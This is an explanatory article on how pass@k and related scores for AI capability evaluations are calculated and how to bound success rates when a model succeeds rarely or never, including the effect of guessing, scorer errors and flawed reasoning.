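# Reporting thresholds for AI capability evaluations that use many sampled attempts

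## What does a pass@k score measure, and how is it calculated?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, such as repairing a program, proving a theorem or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model with the same instructions can fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next. Many evaluations therefore let the model try each problem tens, hundreds or thousands of times, and count the problem as solved if any try succeeds. The usual score is pass@k (read "pass at k"), the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, averaged over the problems.

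A pass@k score is easy to misread because a model that solves a problem once in twenty tries has a pass@100 above 99 percent on it, nearly the same as a model that never fails. Any rule about how many successes justify saying a model "can" do something has to account for how the score is calculated.

### Tasks, attempts and scorers

A task is one problem in an evaluation, with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion of success. An attempt, also called a sample, rollout, trial or generation, is one independent run of the model on that task. The scorer decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as required), an answer key, a proof checker, a human or another model. In hacking exercises it is often a flag, a secret string that an attacker can read only after breaking in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide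 from the developer of the Claude models, calls an attempt a trial and a scorer a grader. It also notes that evaluating an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, tests the model together with the software that runs it.

Pass@k requires each attempt to be marked as a pass or a fail. If the scorer produces a grade instead, someone has to choose a cut-off first. For example, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, counts a grade above 0.75 as a pass.

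Each task then has a per-attempt success rate, p, which is the probability that the scorer accepts one attempt at it under a fixed prompt, tools and limits. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat p as a fixed but unknown number that stays the same even when repeated attempts have different outcomes. They add that p describes difficulty relative to one agent and one scorer, so a task with p = 0.01 for one model may have p = 0.9 for another.

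One attempt gives very little information about p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and made pass@k standard, includes three Python problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. An attempt at the last problem fails 199 times out of 200, so an evaluator who made only one would probably conclude that the model could not solve it.

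Some people also sample a model repeatedly in practice. A programmer who already has the unit tests can generate a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues released Codex with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

### The definition

If one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single task, therefore:

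pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k of a benchmark is the plain average of this quantity over its tasks. Applied to the three Codex problems, as if they made up a whole benchmark, the formula gives these values:

| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

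At k = 1 the formula reduces to p, so pass@1 is the average success rate, which many papers call accuracy. Anthropic's guide explains a pass@1 of 50 percent as success on half the tasks at the first try. That is right as an expected count, but the tasks need not divide into a solvable half and an unsolvable half, because the model could have a 50 percent chance of solving each one.

For larger k, some authors call pass@k "coverage", meaning the fraction of problems that a model can solve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) avoids the word because it suggests that each problem is either solved or not solved. This is a good objection, because the average doesn't show whether a score includes intermediate probabilities or comes from certain success on some problems and certain failure on others. In the table above, for example, the third problem adds 0.394 to the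 sum at k = 100.

### Estimating the score from a finite number of attempts

Nobody knows p. Evaluators make n attempts at a task, observe c successes, and have to estimate pass@k from those two counts. The most direct method is to make exactly k attempts and record a 1 if any of them succeeded and a 0 otherwise. This is correct on average, but Chen and colleagues point out that its variance can be high, since each task contributes all or nothing on the strength of one batch. They made n = 200 attempts per task instead, for values of k up to 100, and used the formula that has since become standard:

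estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it equals zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) different batches of size k among the n attempts. A batch contains no success only if it is drawn entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such batches. The fraction is therefore the share of batches with no success, and one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. The formula thus gives the result of the direct method, averaged over every batch the evaluator could have drawn from the data.

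If a model succeeds in one of five attempts at a task, its pass@2 can be estimated from the ten possible pairs of attempts. Four pairs include the successful attempt and six do not, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If a second task had no successes in five attempts and a third had four, the second task's estimate would be 0 and the third's would be 1, since every pair from the third would include a success. For a benchmark of these three tasks, the estimated pass@2 would be (0.4 + 0 + 1)/3, or 46.7 percent, compared with a pass@1 of 33.3 percent.

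An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. This one is, and the batches show why: any particular batch of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average over all batches has that same expected value. Chen and colleagues reach the result by algebra. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, and the expected share of all-failure batches is the sum, over every possible count i, of

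[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the binomial probabilities for n − k attempts, which add up to 1, so the expression equals (1 − p)^k.

Substituting c/n for p in the definition gives a shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, that is too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and both methods return 0. Both attempts succeed another quarter of the time, and both methods return 1. In the remaining half, one attempt succeeds, and the standard estimator returns 1 while the shortcut returns 0.75. The standard estimator therefore averages 0.75 and the shortcut 0.625. The shortcut is biased because (1 − p)^k is curved, so underestimating p raises the calculated failure probability more than overestimating p by the same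 amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, so the same failure can appear twice in one batch. They found that some of the bias remains even when n is more than five times k, which means a model can score higher merely because someone sampled it more.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With exactly one success, the formula simplifies to k/n. In Chen and colleagues' design, with n = 200 and k = 100, a single success raises a task's score from 0 to 0.5, and with n = k it raises the score from 0 to 1. A benchmark result at large k can therefore depend on a handful of attempts and on whether those attempts were real successes. With no successes, the estimate is 0 for any n, so it does not show how large p might still be.

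### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@100

A model attempts two hypothetical benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On benchmark A, it has a success rate of 0.1 on every task. On benchmark B, it always solves ten tasks and never solves the other ninety.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| Benchmark B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both models have the same accuracy, but retries help greatly on A and not at all on B. These are the two extremes. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that spreading the same average over more very easy and very hard tasks can only lower pass@k.

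A second computational error makes the result too high, whereas the first makes it too low. It comes from putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula, which applies to each task separately. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which three quarters of the tasks have a success rate of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8, for an average of 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88.4 percent, while calculating pass@5 for each task and then averaging gives 75.4 percent.

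As k grows, pass@k depends less on how reliably a model solves a task and more on whether it can solve it at all. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows this by rewriting the score in terms of G(τ), the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of G(τ) over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, about 95 percent of the weight lies on thresholds below 3 percent, so pass@100 is close to the share of tasks that the model solves more often than once in a few dozen tries. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with a non-zero success rate. That share includes tasks the model can pass only through a lucky guess or a fault in the scorer, because the formula doesn't distinguish these from real successes.

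### Reliability and unaided choice

People who rely on an agent for routine work usually care whether it succeeds every time, which pass@k does not measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate from n attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of batches of k attempts that contain only successes. The two scores are equal at k = 1 and differ more as k grows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with p = 0.75, which passes three attempts in a row about 42 percent of the time; its pass@3 is 98 percent.

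On the retail tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average success rate of about 61 percent and a pass^8 of about 25 percent. The drop is partly a sign of erratic behaviour, but if the model had succeeded 61 percent of the time on every task, pass^8 would have been 2 percent. It was much higher because the model solved a sizeable group of tasks almost every time and its failures were concentrated in the rest.

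Two models can have the same pass@k score but very different pass^k scores. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, reports eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the models listed as Grok and Sol each failed five tasks on all eight attempts, so both have a pass@8 of 80 percent. Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt and Grok passed only one on every attempt, so their pass^8 scores are 32 and 4 percent. When Ye and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts into agents' tools, pass@3 stayed relatively stable while pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points.

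The c/n shortcut also fails for pass^k, where it overstates the result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, gives the shortcut (c/n)^k and also refers to the unbiased version. The difference can be large when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight successes in ten attempts, where the unbiased pass^8 is 2.2 percent and the shortcut would give 16.8 percent. *AgentWorld* presents the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten attempts are too few to support that claim, since one more success among them would have raised the estimate to 20 percent, and two more to 100 percent.

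Best-of-k differs from pass@k, although the names sound like synonyms. Under pass@k, the scorer accepts a task if any of the k attempts is right. Chen and colleagues compare this to an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best sample. In best-of-k in the narrower sense, the system has to pick one of its own answers without the scorer's help, and only that answer counts. Chen and colleagues measured both on a version of Codex with additional training, using 100 samples per problem. The model solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample each. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, raised this to 44.5 percent, and letting the unit tests choose raised it to 77.5 percent. Most of the gain from repeated sampling thus depended on having a reliable checker.

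Choosing by majority vote can even make results worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Its pass@20 is 99.9 percent, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of samples grows. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes this pattern in power sampling, a technique that shifts a model towards its already likely outputs. The total probability of correct answers rose, but the probability of the leading wrong answer rose more. Pass@k is the right score for someone who can check answers easily, but it overstates the results everyone else will get.

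### Conditions for a valid score

The formulas above hold only for a fixed evaluation pipeline. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) lists its parts as the benchmark, the prompt, the sampling method, the resource limit, the answer-extraction rule and the scorer. Changing any of these changes p. The pipeline also includes how system failures are handled. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts interface errors and other system failures as unsuccessful attempts, so its success rates partly measure the infrastructure.

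Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the output, and the best value depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which can help when k is large because only one attempt has to be right. If a paper reports each score at its own best temperature, its pass@1 and pass@100 describe two different pipelines and are not based on the same set of success rates.

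The attempts at a task must also be independent, which Milletarì and Kundu rightly treat as a modelling assumption rather than a fact about agents. Each attempt has to start afresh, without files left over from an earlier run or hints about why it failed. Ye and colleagues run every attempt in its own isolated container for this reason. If a model always produces the same output, a hundred attempts are no more informative than one. If the model learns from earlier attempts, the result may still be useful, but p is no longer constant and the formula does not apply. Stopping at the first success can also bias the estimate of p. When p = 0.5, an evaluator who stops there and records one divided by the number of attempts will report 0.69 on average.

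The number of attempts per task, n, must be at least k. A pass@100 score computed from 50 attempts per task is an extrapolation that needs further assumptions, because 50 attempts are too few to form a batch of 100.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the 2025 paper with the same short title) describes code that wrongly sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number of tests that one program passed. A program that passes four out of ten tests then receives a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes two out of five receives 1.000, although both programs failed their task. Because the tests all examine the same program, they are parts of a single attempt. The correct values are therefore n = 1 and c = 0, which are not enough data to estimate pass@5.

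Jiang and colleagues say the error is current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own framework, and their figure for the inflation (0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1) comes from synthetic data. It remains unknown how common the error is elsewhere. Their small trial on real software does show that partial credit can be much higher than the success rate. One coding agent made a single attempt at each of five repair tasks from one repository. Its programs passed 80 percent of the hidden tests on average but fixed only one of the five problems.

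## What can be concluded when no attempt, or only one, succeeds?

The standard estimate of pass@k is zero when every attempt fails and can be high after a single success. Neither number gives the range of per-attempt success rates p that are compatible with the result. For now, we assume a perfect scorer, so every recorded success is real. Even then, sampling error leaves p uncertain.

### No successes

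The chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, shows which values of p fit such a result. At p = 10 percent, thirty failures in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so they are fairly good evidence that p is lower. At p = 1 percent they would happen 74 percent of the time, so they hardly count against that rate at all. The usual convention is to keep every value of p that would produce the observed failures at least 5 percent of the time. The largest such value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

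upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound. If the true rate p is above the bound, the chance of seeing no successes is below 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that p lies below the bound, since that probability would also depend on what the evaluator believed about p beforehand.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained it to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for interpreting complication rates of zero, provided n is above 30.

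Because pass@k rises with p, substituting the bound on p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a bound on pass@k for the task, which is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | Rule of three | Upper bound on pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 25.9% |

In the third row, a hundred failures produce an estimated pass@100 of 0 but are compatible with a true pass@100 of 95 percent. The same is true whenever k equals n. An evaluator would need about 5,800 attempts, all failures, to bring the upper bound on pass@100 down to 5 percent.

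Chang (2026) states in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that a finite run of failures can support the claim that the success rate p is below some small number ε, but never that p = 0. For 95 percent confidence, the run must contain at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) failures, which is 299 for ε = 1 percent and 2,995 for ε = 0.1 percent.

These numbers also hold only if the evaluator chose n in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that p is below 1 percent and plans 299 attempts. If exactly one succeeds, she continues to 473, because one success in 473 also gives a 95 percent bound just below 1 percent. A model with p equal to 1 percent would pass the first check 5.0 percent of the time and the second another 2.6 percent, so the procedure wrongly clears it 7.6 percent of the time. When the stopping point depends on the results, Chang's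 remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with 95 percent probability.

Using the upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake. After a hundred failures, an evaluator who did so would expect three successes in the next hundred attempts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It favors a Bayesian approach, in which the evaluator states a prior (a probability distribution for p that reflects what she already knows) and updates it with the data. Even priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After a hundred failures, a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives an average of 0.98 percent for p. The Jeffreys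 prior, another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 0.50 percent. Almost all of that difference comes from the priors, so a report should not present either figure as a measured success rate.

### One success

If exactly one of n attempts succeeds, the estimated pass@k is k/n, the chance that a random batch of k of those attempts includes the successful one. A model that solves a task once in 16 attempts therefore has an estimated pass@12, a metric OpenAI has used in its own evaluations, of 75 percent. This estimate is weak evidence that the model can solve the task dependably. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would get exactly one success in 16 about 14 percent of the time, and a model with a 20 percent chance would do so about 11 percent of the time. The result barely distinguishes the two, although their true pass@12 scores are 11 and 93 percent.

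For one success in 16 attempts, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate runs from 0.16 to 30.2 percent. At the lower rate, 16 attempts would produce one or more successes 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper rate they would produce one or none equally often. The corresponding range for pass@12 is 1.9 to 98.7 percent, which excludes very few possible values.

More attempts narrow the interval for p, but they don't narrow the interval for pass@k if k grows as well. One success in 100 attempts gives an interval for p of 0.03 to 5.4 percent. The estimated pass@100 is then 100 percent, but its interval runs from 2.5 to 99.6 percent. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of pass@k for whole benchmarks, where it has a high variance when k is close to the number of attempts. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error in the benchmark's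 score, because the estimator is unbiased and errors on different tasks partly cancel, but it doesn't make the result for any one task more certain.

With a perfect scorer, a single success still proves that p is above zero, which failures cannot prove. It mostly leaves open how far above zero p is.

### Choosing an interval

The most familiar error bar is the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for c successes in n attempts is the square root of (c/n)(1 − c/n)/n. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. When no attempt succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, even though the true rate could be several percent. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, fails in the same way because there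 are only failures to draw from.

Several better methods exist. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of p, so it doesn't collapse at zero. Bayesian intervals take the middle 95 percent of the distribution that results from updating a prior. For 16 attempts, the two-sided 95 percent intervals are:

| Method | p, no successes | p, one success | pass@12, one success |
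|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −5.6% to 18.1% | not meaningful |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 20.6% | 0.16% to 30.2% | 2% to 99% |
| Wilson | 0% to 19.4% | 1.1% to 28.3% | 13% to 98% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 14.3% | 0.7% to 25.7% | 8% to 97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.15% to 19.5% | 1.5% to 28.7% | 16% to 98% |

(The Jeffreys interval starts at exactly 0 after no successes because statisticians set it there by convention.)

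With no successes in n = 16 attempts, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 20.6 percent, whereas the earlier formula gives 17.1 percent. The bounds differ because a two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, and with no successes there can be no error at the lower end. The upper limit of the "95 percent" interval therefore has 97.5 percent confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* points out. Either bound is acceptable if it is identified in the report.

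Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test intervals for a success rate. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent normal intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide in practice.

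That advice is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but not for tasks a model almost never solves. The simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so only about one in a hundred was below 1 percent, and further checks used rates centred on about 17 percent or more. When the true rate is close to zero, the recommended intervals can be badly wrong. Suppose the true rate is 1.1 percent and the evaluator makes 16 attempts. At least one attempt succeeds in 16 percent of such evaluations, and in all of those the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true rate in only 1.3 percent of all such evaluations. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the interval from the uniform prior never contains it, because even after 16 failures its lower end is 0.15 percent. That lower end is above zero because of the prior, so it isn't evidence that the model has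 some ability.

Clopper–Pearson is therefore the safer default when successes are absent or very rare, since it guarantees at least the stated confidence for every value of p, although this makes its intervals wider. None of these intervals applies directly to the pass@k of a whole benchmark, where each task has its own p. For that case, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates both the success rates and their spread, and say it is unclear to them how best to build a conventional interval.

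### Failures on many tasks

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks. Applying the rule of three to all 5,000 failures gives an upper bound of 0.06 percent, which is valid only for the average success rate over the 50 tasks. The bound holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because for a given average, the chance of seeing no success is highest when all the tasks have the same success rate.

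A model that succeeded 3 percent of the time on one task and never on the other 49 would also average 0.06 percent. Pooling the failures therefore doesn't tighten the bound on any individual task, which remains 3 percent after 100 failures. For pass@100, treating each task's hundred attempts as one batch gives 50 batches without a success, so the benchmark's pass@100 is at most 5.8 percent, while the pass@100 of any one task could still be 95 percent. If one of the 50 tasks is much more dangerous than the rest, the benchmark figure is the wrong one to quote.

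The opposite mistake is to average the 50 separate bounds and report that the mean rate could be 3 percent, which is fifty times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how this pessimism compounds when people combine several rule-of-three bounds.

More often, the model solves some tasks and the evaluator wants a bound for those it didn't solve. Bounds calculated separately for each of these tasks are too low, because the evaluator has selected the tasks on which the model had the worst luck. Suppose the model has a 5 percent success rate on each of 50 tasks and attempts each one 100 times. It has a 0.6 percent chance of failing every attempt at a given task, but a 26 percent chance of doing so on at least one of the 50. The evaluator would then report that the success rate on that task is below 3 percent, when it is actually 5 percent.

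Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem for cases such as mutations that never appear in a sample of patients. Their question is how common the most common unseen category could be. If tasks take the place of mutations and attempts the place of patients, the answer is a bound on the highest success rate among the failed tasks. The simplest valid bound for M tasks with n attempts each is

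ln(M/0.05)/n

which is 6.9 percent for 50 tasks and 100 attempts. M has to be the number of tasks attempted. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the tasks that failed loses the promised confidence, and the example shows why: with one failed task, that count would bring back the faulty 3 percent. They also derive bounds that use the pattern of successes and can be somewhat tighter, but the possible gain is limited because the number of tasks enters only through its logarithm. If 10 of the 50 tasks failed throughout, replacing 50 with 10 would lower the bound from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, and Colombi and colleagues prove that no method valid for all success rates can do better than that order of magnitude.

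No correction is needed, however, if the evaluator decides beforehand to make a claim only if every attempt fails on all 50 tasks. The 3 percent bound then holds even for the task with the highest success rate, because any task with a rate above 3 percent would, on its own, have produced a success at least 95 percent of the time and prevented the claim.

All of these bounds concern the 50 tasks in the test. The 5,000 attempts provide much less evidence about similar, untested tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 100 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 attempts are equivalent to about 460 independent ones, and the bound on the average rises from 0.06 to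 0.65 percent. This adjustment is rough because the formula was designed for variances, not for runs of failures.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

A confidence bound shows which rates remain plausible, but not how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. That depends on how likely the same result would have been under the alternatives. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for harm rates in safety tests where evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output. Its arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no outcome, so success at a dangerous task can take the place of a harmful output.

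Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. After n trials with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and compares harmful-output rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. No harmful output would occur in 59 percent of tests at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher one from 50 to 44 percent. If the rates were 1 and 0.5 percent, seeing no harmful output would lower it from 50 to about 7 percent.

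The number of trials needed to reach a given ratio grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur gives these figures for clean results with r = 0.5, and the first row matches the run lengths from Chang's formula:

| What the clean result has to show | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% chance of a clean result at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
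| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A limited budget restricts how far a result can shift the odds, and Kaur calls the largest possible shift the result's evidential ceiling. This ceiling implies a minimum rate below which a clean result cannot meet the chosen standard. The minimum is approximately −ln τ/[N(1 − r)], where N is the largest feasible number of independent trials and τ is the required likelihood ratio. With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, it is 0.0014 percent, or about one in 72,000. With the same r and τ, it is 0.14 percent for an evaluator who can make only 1,000 attempts at one task.

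These limits depend on the hypotheses as well as on the budget. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate is demanding, and an evaluator may care more about whether the model can do the task at all. Setting r = 0 tests this by comparing the rate with zero. This only halves the minimum rate, so Kaur's conclusion about very rare events still holds. With r = 0 and τ = 0.05, the criterion becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, the same as the zero-success bound.

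The choice of r matters much more for a single success. If the alternative is p = 0 and the scorer is perfect, one success refutes it. If the alternative is half the rate, one success may be weak evidence for the higher rate or may favour the lower one. In Kaur's example with 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. At 1 and 0.5 percent, one harmful output favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

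Better prompts or tools can also strengthen the evidence, because p depends on the setup and they can raise it for a model that has the ability. If improved tools raised p from 0.1 to 10 percent, 29 failures would be as informative as 2,995 were before. Kaur makes the same point with a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1 percent. However, the 90 percent figure has to come from tests on a model known to have the ability. A campaign in which each prompt builds on the last also counts as only one trial, no matter how many prompts it contains.

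## When is a rare success only guessing or a scoring error?

Scorers make mistakes, and a model can guess correctly. The false-success rate, f, is the probability that the scorer accepts an attempt made without the ability the task is meant to test. A small f hardly affects pass@1, but a false success becomes much more likely over hundreds of attempts, and one is enough to count the task as solved.

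### How false successes accumulate

If a model has no real ability to solve a task, f takes the place of p in the pass@k formula. The evaluation then counts the task as solved with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k, which rises quickly with k:

| False-success rate f | k = 10 | k = 32 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (1 in 30) | 28.8% | 66.2% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
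| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A 1 percent chance of guessing right on each attempt becomes a 27.5 percent chance of "solving" the task in 32 attempts and a 63.4 percent chance in 100. Even a scorer that wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand would produce about 9.5 false solves at k = 100 on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

That figure assumes that f is the same for every task, which, as with p, gives the highest total for a given average. If f were 10 percent for one task and zero for the other 99, the average would still be 0.1 percent, but there would be only one false solve. An evaluator who knows only the average f can therefore calculate the largest number of false solves to expect, but not which tasks they would occur on.

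### Lucky guesses

Guessing is easiest when a task has few possible answers. The 2025 paper *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100 percent. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would do the same. Each guess would be right 3.3 percent of the time, so within 100 attempts per problem the program would guess the correct answer to 97 percent of the problems.

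On a second test set, which differed more from the training problems, the same model solved more problems than versions of it with further training when k was large. Its advantage depended on problems it solved only rarely, and the share of problems counted as solved fell sharply once the paper required a success rate of at least 2.5 percent. Guessing could produce this pattern, but so could a weak real ability spread over many problems, and the curves alone don't show which it was.

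Benchmark designers can make guessing harder. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects. Each answer must have less than a 1 percent chance of being guessed without doing the mathematics, and reviewers check for this. The limit works well for a single attempt, but over k = 100 attempts at a problem just inside it, a guesser would have a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer. To keep that probability below 5 percent, the chance f of guessing correctly on one attempt must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/k), or roughly 0.05/k, which is 0.05 percent at k = 100 and 0.005 percent at k = 1,000.

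Many FrontierMath answers are probably far harder to guess than the rule requires, so this limit on the rule's guarantee is not evidence that models succeeded on the benchmark by guessing. The definition of a guess also matters. A model that works out a few small cases and narrows the answer to five candidates has done some of the mathematics, and will then guess correctly about 20 percent of the time.

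### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* because of a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding final answers that pass an automatic check. This training raises pass@1, but at large k the original "base" model often matches or overtakes the trained one. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes came from bad reasoning.

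They proposed a stricter score, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its chain of thought (CoT) and its answer are correct. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The score uses the usual pass@k estimator, where c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

Suppose 8 of 1,000 attempts give the right answer but only 2 of those contain sound reasoning. The estimated pass@100 is 57 percent, while the estimated CoT-pass@100 is 19 percent.

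Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained in this way, for values of k up to 1,024. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one three times. On the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up with the trained model on pass@k but stayed behind on CoT-pass@k at every k. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a fifth benchmark, which had many physics problems.

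AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has an f of 0.1 percent and would "solve" 64 percent of the problems at k = 1,024. But the base model's errors were not blind guesses. In one problem about a rhombus, it wrongly assumed the shape was a square, put the centre in the wrong place and still got the correct answer, 480.

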